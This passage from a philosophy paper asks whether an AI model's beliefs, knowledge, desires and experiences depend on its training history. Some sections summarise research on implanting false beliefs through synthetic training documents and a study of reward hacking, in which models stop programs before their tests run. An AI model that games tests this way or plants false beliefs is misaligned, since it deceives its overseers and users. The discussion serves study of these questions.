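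Chalmers says that this kind of editing in effect changes a system's beliefs, though he accepts that the edited state seems fragile. He notes that the method identifies the state by its effects on what the model writes, and hardly at all by the information it carries. The dispute is therefore mainly about present dispositions. An edited model that answers "Rome" to one prompt and "Paris" to another does poorly on Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion, so it is probably best to say that it has no settled belief about where the Eiffel Tower is. We can say this without knowing how the model became inconsistent.

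An unusual history doesn't seem to prevent the edited state from having content. On the chain account, "Eiffel Tower" and "Rome" still refer to the tower and the city, because the edit didn't change the origin of either name. On a function-based account, training gave this part of the network the function of supplying information about a subject, and the edit made it supply the wrong information, much as a flicked pellet makes a frog shoot out its tongue. So the edited state can count as misrepresenting the tower on both accounts.

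Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) worry in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that an edit comes without a source or context, whereas a person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and why. They also doubt that a few steps of optimization would amount to rational belief revision, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to revise its beliefs. These are good reasons to expect an edit to leave inconsistencies behind, and in their experiments edits did generalize poorly to related facts. But they give no reason to think that a model with consistent dispositions would lack the belief because an edit had produced those dispositions, since people also have beliefs that they acquired irrationally.

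### Falsehoods implanted with documents

A slower method is to train a model on many documents written as if a falsehood were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, usually implanting one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, to an inverse cube law of gravity. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents, and the researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

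The researchers then tested how deeply the model believed the claim. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told models that their training had included something false and asked for their real opinions, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, except some of the most absurd. Under the same pressure, models often abandoned claims that the researchers had only put in the prompt, and direct edits did poorly throughout. Longer reasoning made little difference, and models changed their position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

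Probes gave a more mixed result. Ordinary truth probes usually classified the implanted falsehoods as true. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to find the false ones. These probes identified most of them, but missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe identifies a false claim, the model may still believe it. The probe may have detected something else, such as the synthetic documents using more words for surprise than ordinary text.

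In one variation, they put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models still came to believe all but the most absurd claims. But when they trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true, it didn't believe the claim afterwards. So whether training produces a belief or only a pretence can depend on how the training presents the material. This dependence is causal, since the two kinds of training lead to different parameters.

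*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking for an implanted belief is essentially the same as checking for any other, and that how much a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on its content rather than its origin. Slocum and colleagues' results fit this fairly well, because plausible claims took hold and absurd ones were fragile even though they were all implanted in the same way. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text.

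However, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a difference that ordinary tests don't detect. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by stopping a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Telling a model during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this, so the researchers tried implanting the same idea beforehand, with about 56,000 documents. The model passed tests of belief similar to those above. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without the implanted belief, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Documents that created a new association, instead of overriding an old one, did steer later learning as intended.

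Two models can therefore give the same answers in conversation and still learn differently afterwards. This difference lies in their present parameters, so it isn't evidence that the content of a belief depends constitutively on history. An account based only on present parameters can add a requirement about how a belief responds to further training.

The false documents are also a problem for accounts that base the standard of truth on training. The developers chose these texts because they were false, and training rewarded the model for predicting them. By that measure, a state that leads the model to write "450°F" is succeeding. Yet setting a smart oven to that temperature for an ordinary cake is clearly a mistake. A defender could reply that Llama's earlier fine-tuning had already made truth the standard for its states, and that the new state inherited it. This seems reasonable, but it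 means that a belief's standard can come from a different stage of training than the belief itself.

### Parameters from another network

MEND and an earlier method, KE, use a second network to predict how a model's parameters should change. According to Meng and colleagues, models edited with either method often repeated the new fact without generalizing it properly. Even perfect edits would raise the question of whether a model's beliefs depend on its training history, especially if a network could one day generate all of another model's parameters at once. The new model's states would have no past effects, so they could not have been selected for their effects.

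On Millikan's teleosemantic view, learned beliefs get their functions from the mechanisms that form them. If training had shaped the generating network to produce models that answer truthfully, a new model's states could have the function of helping it do so from the start. On the chain account, the new model would inherit referents if the generator had learned its names from human text, directly or through other models. On both accounts, the relevant history would belong mostly to the generator.

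### Transformers compiled from a program

A network's parameters need not come from training. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that converts programs in a language called RASP into working transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Interpretability researchers test their methods on these transformers because they already know what each one computes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to convert compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained models, so the distribution of a network's weights does not always show whether it was trained.

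A compiled model has a history even though it was never trained. Suppose a programmer types in a table of latitudes and compiles a model that answers whether Rome or New York is further north. She learned both names from other people and intends to use them as they do, which is what Kripke required and what critics say a trained model lacks. Wheeler's view that a model's words refer because of its designers also fits this model much better than a trained one, since she entered each city herself. If she mistypes a latitude, the model has an error by the standard of what she meant it to do. So historical accounts can allow an untrained model to have content, provided it was designed in the right way.

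Small compiled networks also make it possible to find real duplicates with different pasts. A network with ten one-bit parameters has only 1,024 possible settings, so at least two of any 1,025 such networks must have identical parameters. Suppose a security firm trains a tiny network to sound an alarm when a door is open and the house is empty, and a bank's programmer compiles another that approves a loan when the applicant has a job and a guarantor. Both networks check whether two inputs are both on, so they could easily be identical.

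If someone swapped the two chips, both devices would work exactly as before. An account based only on the past would imply that the burglar alarm now contained states about jobs and guarantors, which is hard to believe. A chip's current input connections seem to matter more than its past. A language model can't be reassigned as easily, because its inputs are words that already refer to things.

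## Which attributions survive a change of history

A duplicate of a trained model gives the same answers to the same questions, but some things that are true of the original may not be true of the duplicate. People say that a model has learned French, knows the capital of Poland, believes something about Peano or wants to finish a job, and these descriptions differ in what they require of the model's past. Suppose all four are true of some trained model. We can ask which would also be true of a copy of it, of a twin-text model (Model B, if the original is Model A) and of a historyless model.

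### What the parameters fix

Models with the same architecture and parameters compute the same probabilities from the same input. They therefore share every disposition that depends only on those probabilities, such as answering "Warsaw" 90% of the time, translating French well or flattering people who ask for criticism. The input here means everything that reaches the network, including hidden instructions from the developers and saved notes. Two copies with different notes about a customer may behave differently, but only because their inputs differ.

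Some words that seem to describe only a thing's dispositions also depend on what group it belongs to. Millikan points out that Swampman is neither quick nor slow, because these words compare a person with their biological group and he doesn't belong to one. This matters less for software, because we can compare a model with no history to any other models we like. If it wins more chess games than they do, it is better at chess.

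### Remembering and recognizing

As Davidson pointed out, Swampman can't recognize old friends or remember a house. Recognizing and remembering both require an earlier encounter, and remembering probably also requires that the encounter caused the present memory. These requirements come from the meanings of the words, so even an internalist about belief can accept them, just as everyone accepts that a widow must once have had a spouse. "Has learned" works the same way, so a model with no history can speak French without having learned it.

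Programmers often use "recognize" to mean only "classify". A historyless model can pick out the French sentences in a document, so in this weaker sense it recognizes French. It can also acquire real memories quickly. If a customer gives her name at the start of a conversation and the model uses it an hour later, it remembers her name just as a trained model would, because this memory requires no history before the conversation.

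Suppose a company copies a model halfway through a conversation, along with the text so far, and both the original and the copy then greet the customer by name. The copy wasn't running when she gave her name, but her message caused the text that the copy uses, so it seems pedantic to deny that the copy remembers it. Anyone who attributes beliefs to particular copies, as historical theories must, can still allow memories to pass from one copy to another.

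### Knowing

Hofweber and colleagues describe knowledge as belief that is true and especially well supported, though philosophers disagree about the details. Truth alone isn't enough, because someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is.

A historyless model is in a similar position when it outputs that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. If Kraków had been the capital for the past century, people would have written different text, and a model trained on it would probably output "Kraków". The historyless model would still output "Warsaw", because its parameters came from noise and would be the same. A copied model's output would probably change, because its parameters depend on the original's, which depend on the text.

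Present reliability does not seem to be enough for knowledge. The historyless model gets as many capitals right as the trained one, but its reliability is a coincidence, because nothing connects its answers with the cities.

Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish what a model knows from what we can learn by using it. We can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, although the snow doesn't know anything. A model with no training history is a worse source than the snow in one respect, because animals made the tracks but Poland had no effect on the model. People could learn about Poland from it only if they had checked its answers or found out that it matched a trained model.

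Some knowledge may not require a long history. If a model with no training history works through a proof during a conversation, its support for the conclusion is the proof it has just produced. *Swamp Mary's revenge* (Mandik, 2008) defends arguments that rely on the possibility of someone who knows what it is like to see red without ever having seen it. If such a person is possible, knowing what an experience is like doesn't require having had it.

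### Beliefs about people, substances and social categories

On the chain account, Model A's belief about Peano is about Aldo and Model B's is about Bruno. Beliefs about natural kinds could differ in the same way, but only if the difference never reached the training text. Suppose a few old letters praise the yellow dye from a plant that died out before any botanist examined it. The plant could have been one species in World A and another in World B, with the same letters in both. Models trained on those letters could be duplicates, yet an externalist would say they have beliefs about different plants.

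Socially defined terms leave less room for models with the same parameters to have different beliefs. Burge's patient could match his double in another community because neither had looked up "arthritis", but a language model has usually been trained on the definition. If doctors in World B used the word for ailments outside the joints, their textbooks would too, and training on them would produce different parameters. Much of what depends on the community in Burge's story would therefore affect the parameters of a model trained on that community's texts. The exceptions are standards that nobody writes down, such as the taste by which cheese graders judge maturity.

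On the causal-chain account of reference, a model with no history would have none of these beliefs, because no chain would connect its words to referents. An externalist who emphasizes present surroundings could still hold that the model's users give its words their referents.

### Arithmetic and logic

The numbers in 7 + 5 = 12, by contrast, must be the same in World A and World B, and "P and Q" must imply "P" in both. The Twin Earth and arthritis arguments therefore give us no reason to think that Models A and B have different beliefs about arithmetic or logic.

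It is harder to say whether a model with no training history has these beliefs about sums. Millikan concludes that Swampman "thinks neither truly nor falsely", and Davidson that he has no thoughts at all, so both imply that he has no beliefs about sums. But Davidson's example of a word that Swampman can't mean is "house", and Millikan's cases against the view that present dispositions determine content involve a wife, molybdenum and mechanical rabbits. It isn't clear that these examples carry over to numbers. On the conceptual role view, a state means addition if it takes part in the right inferences, and the historyless model's states do.

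Errors are harder to attribute without a training history. Suppose a trained model and a duplicate with no history both add correctly up to 12 digits but fail to carry a one in longer sums. We would say that the trained model is adding and sometimes gets it wrong, and we can justify this by pointing out that the people who wrote its training text were adding. The duplicate could instead be correctly performing another operation that matches addition only for short numbers. To tell which, we would have to ask it to check its work. If it finds the missing one and corrects the total, its present dispositions are enough for us to call the first answer a mistake. If it never does, there may be no fact about which operation it means by "plus".

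### Descriptions and the present conversation

A descriptive belief is about whatever fits the description. Models A and B can both believe that whoever wrote down the axioms knew some logic, and this is the same belief in both worlds, although a different man makes it true in each. But what some words in such a belief refer to may depend on history. In "Whoever wrote down the axioms was Italian", the word "Italian" refers to a particular country, so on the chain account a model with no history could not have that belief.

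Beliefs about the present conversation have a better chance of surviving, because the prompt directly affects the activations of even a model with no training history. The best candidate is probably a belief such as that the same word occurs twice in the prompt, which requires little more than the words themselves and the idea of sameness. The belief that the user is impatient is more doubtful. The user typed the message, so the belief may be about the right person, but nothing in the model's past connects any of its states with impatience. Davidson might deny at first that the model has either belief, since he thinks Swampman needs time to acquire a causal history. Millikan would deny that it has either, however long the conversation lasted.

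### Desires, intentions and confidence

Davidson thinks outside events and objects help identify desires, intentions and hopes as well as beliefs. For a desire, this affects what would satisfy it. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth overnight. He wakes up thirsty, wants water and drinks a glass of XYZ. If his thoughts are still about H2O, he hasn't got what he wanted, although he is no longer thirsty and stops looking for a drink. We could reply that he also wanted something to drink, and that XYZ satisfied this more general desire. Either way, his past can affect whether he got what he wanted, but not when he stops looking.

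Many goals that people give language models hardly depend on history. If a model's goal is to cut a paragraph to 100 words or make a program pass its tests, the same result would satisfy the goal of any duplicate with a different history. Goals about particular people or substances vary with history in the same way as beliefs about them.

Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires through some combination of representations and dispositions to act. They think the crucial question for language models is whether the outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them, and they find the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. A duplicate with no history would do exactly as well in those games. Most teleosemanticists would still deny that it had any goals, because their theory implies, as Peters explains, that Swampman lacks desires and intentions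 as well as beliefs.

Intentions that concern only the future probably survive a change of history. A model that has settled on a rhyme before writing the line is in a state that controls its later words, and its duplicates are in the same state. Some intentions also refer to the past. If a historyless model intends to finish the report it began yesterday, it can write a report, but it can't carry out that intention because it didn't begin one.

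Degrees of confidence survive on at least one account. Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure a model's strength of belief using only its next-token probabilities, which duplicates share. But two models can have the same confidence in different claims. Suppose Models A and B are both 90% confident that Peano had no birthmark. In fact Aldo had one and Bruno didn't, though nobody recorded this. A common way to score confidence is

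$$(c - t)^2,$$

where $c$ is the confidence, $t$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.81 and Model B scores 0.01, although their parameters are identical. An internalist can accept these scores too, because the belief that the mathematician known around here as "Peano" had no birthmark is false in World A and true in World B.

### Whether the state is a belief at all

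A state could lose its content and still work like a belief. *Teleosemantics and Swampman: Defanging an Intuition* describes two possible results for Swampman on teleosemantic theories. His mental states might not be about anything, or he might have no mental states at all, except perhaps experiences. In the first case, a model with no training history might rely on a state when answering questions, just as the trained model relies on a belief, but the state would have no content. Calling it a belief would be odd, since a belief normally has to be a belief *that* something is so.

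If present use determines the stance, the states of a model with no training history qualify whenever the trained model's do, but they don't qualify if training must have made truth their standard. Model B's states keep the stance on either view, because Model B was trained on the same text and feedback as the original model.

### Experience

Some philosophers identify conscious experience with a form of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* describes one reason, which is that if you look at a tree and try to attend to your experience instead, you seem to find only more features of the tree. If experience is representation and representation requires a history, then a being with no history has no conscious experience.

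Fred Dretske accepted this result. McIntyre explains in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?* that, for Dretske, a system represents a property only if it has the function of indicating that property. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske linked experience to inherited functions and thought to functions acquired through learning. Swampman has inherited no functions. If training counts as learning, then on this view a language model could have thoughts but would have no experiences.

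Speaks (2009), in *Inverted earth*, explains that Michael Tye tried to avoid the result for Swampman by applying an evolutionary theory of content only to evolved creatures. For Swampman, Tye suggested a different theory, perhaps based on what causes his states in normal conditions where he now lives. Ned Block objected by imagining that Swampman moves to a planet where every colour is reversed, wearing lenses that reverse them back. Everything would look the same to him, but once the new planet had become normal, the same experiences would represent different colours. Block's case therefore implies that what Swampman feels can't just be what he represents. Tye later argued that the best conditions for seeing are those without lenses, even for Swampman. Speaks asks whether this reply works for a duplicate that first appeared on the other planet with the lenses already in.

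In a 1998 review summarized on PhilPeople, Block allows that reasonable people can disagree about whether Swampman's states have content. But he expects they would be inclined to accept that a child of Swampman and Swampwoman had experiences. A defender of Dretske could perhaps agree, since the child would have inherited traits that helped its parents survive. The child would then be conscious although its parents were not, which is not much easier to believe than that the child has no experiences.

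Theories that rely on evolution also have trouble with real animals. Schroeder's *Monsters Among Us* describes experiments in which surgeons redirected the optic nerves of infant ferrets and hamsters to parts of the brain that normally handle hearing or touch. Those areas came to resemble visual areas, and the animals behaved as though they could see, though not well. Schroeder argues that an evolutionary theory implies that they do not see, because the areas evolved for another purpose. It may help to include functions acquired through learning, but Schroeder points out that Swampman has no history of learning either.

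A representational theory of experience doesn't have to make experience depend on history. *Representational Theories of Consciousness* mentions Georges Rey and David Chalmers as philosophers who base experience on narrow content, which Swampman would share with Davidson. It also gives two arguments that experience depends on things outside the subject, but describes neither as very strong.

### The attributions compared

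The table assumes that the original model fits each description and that the same community uses the copy. The twin-text column compares Model B with Model A.

| Attribution | Copied model | Twin-text model | Historyless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "Warsaw" 90% of the time | Survives on every account | Survives on every account | Survives on every account |
| Has learned French | Survives, through the original's training | Survives | Lapses on every account |
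| Knows that Warsaw is Poland's capital | Survives | Survives | Lapses on most accounts; survives if present reliability is enough |
| Believes something about Peano | Survives, about the same man | Chain and function-based accounts: now about Bruno. Present-state accounts: narrow content survives | Chain and function-based accounts: lapses. Present-state accounts: narrow content survives |
| Believes that 7 + 5 = 12 | Survives | Survives on every account | Present-state accounts: survives. Function-based accounts: lapses |
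| Believes that whoever wrote the axioms knew some logic | Survives | Survives | Present-state accounts: survives. Chain account: survives only if its words need no chain. Function-based accounts: lapses |
| Believes that a word occurs twice in the prompt | Survives, about its own prompt | Survives, about its own prompt | Present-state accounts: survives. Function-based accounts: lapses |
| Wants Peano to have a statue | Survives, about the same man | Chain and function-based accounts: now about Bruno. Present-state accounts: narrow content survives | Chain and function-based accounts: lapses. Present-state accounts: narrow content survives |
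| Is 90% confident of a claim | Survives | The number survives; the claim may change | The number survives; any claim lapses or survives as a belief would |
| Has states that count as beliefs | Survives | Survives | Survives if present use is enough; lapses if training must set the standard |
| Has experiences | Survives | Survives | Dretske's theory: lapses. Narrow theories: survives |

The desire for a statue shows how a row works. Suppose training has given Model A the goal of having a statue of Peano built, and it runs as an agent that raises money. A copy of Model A has the same goal, about the same man. On the chain account, Model B's goal is a statue of Bruno, because its training text traces back to him. Function-based accounts probably give the same result, since training kept Model B's states because they helped it get facts about Bruno right. On a present-state account, both models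 want a statue of whoever people around them call "Peano".

These accounts disagree more sharply if someone moves Model A to World B. Admirers there put up a statue of Bruno, and Model A reads the news and stops raising money. An externalist who emphasizes the past has to say that its desire is still unsatisfied, and probably always will be, because the Aldo of World B died as a baby and nobody plans to build him a statue. An externalist who emphasizes present surroundings and a defender of present-state accounts will both say that Model A got what it wanted. A model with no history would also raise money and stop when it read the same news. On the chain account, it had not wanted a statue of any particular person, unless a user had mentioned the name.

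### What goes with a lost attribution

A model doesn't become harder to predict when an attribution no longer applies to it. Millikan denies that Swampman, Davidson's accidental duplicate, thinks, but accepts that we could learn a lot about Davidson by examining Swampman, for example that Davidson is tall, speaks French with an accent and can be persuaded to play the piano. Similarly, we could learn how a trained model behaves by testing a duplicate with no training history.

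Without a training history, we can no longer explain a model's computation by its past success. A trained model has a strong connection between Poland and Warsaw because that connection improved its earlier predictions. The fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital also affected what people wrote, which helps explain why the model's answers match the facts. We could trace exactly the same computation in a model with the same parameters but no training history, but we could not explain why that computation produces answers that match the facts.

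On function-based accounts, a model produced by random noise also cannot malfunction, because it has no function to fail at. Suppose noise produces two files that differ in a few parameters, and when asked for the capital of Poland, one answers "Warsaw" and the other "Kraków". The second answer is false given what the words mean in English, but neither file is broken. If the same few parameters changed in a trained model, we could say that the change had damaged it. Most users could manage without this distinction, because they mainly need to know whether the answer is true.

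Whether a model can be credited with knowledge matters more when people can't check its answers themselves. One reason to trust a well-trained model on an unfamiliar subject is that facts about the subject influenced its training. We have no such reason to trust a model without a training history, unless we know that it matches a trained one.

A change of history may also affect moral claims. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on one important view, whether something can be harmed depends on whether it has desires that can be satisfied or frustrated, though they add that consciousness may also be necessary. If desires are enough and a trained model has them, then on a historical theory of desire, frustrating a desire could harm the trained model but not its historyless duplicate, although both would object in the same words. If a change of history only alters what a desire is about,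 the duplicate could still be harmed in this way, but by different events. Someone who finds the first result unacceptable could reject the historical theory or deny that the capacity to be harmed depends on desires alone. Papineau took the second option when he suggested that swamp people might be conscious without having beliefs, but his student's reply about cows and pigs shows that consciousness alone may not explain why killing swamp people is wrong.
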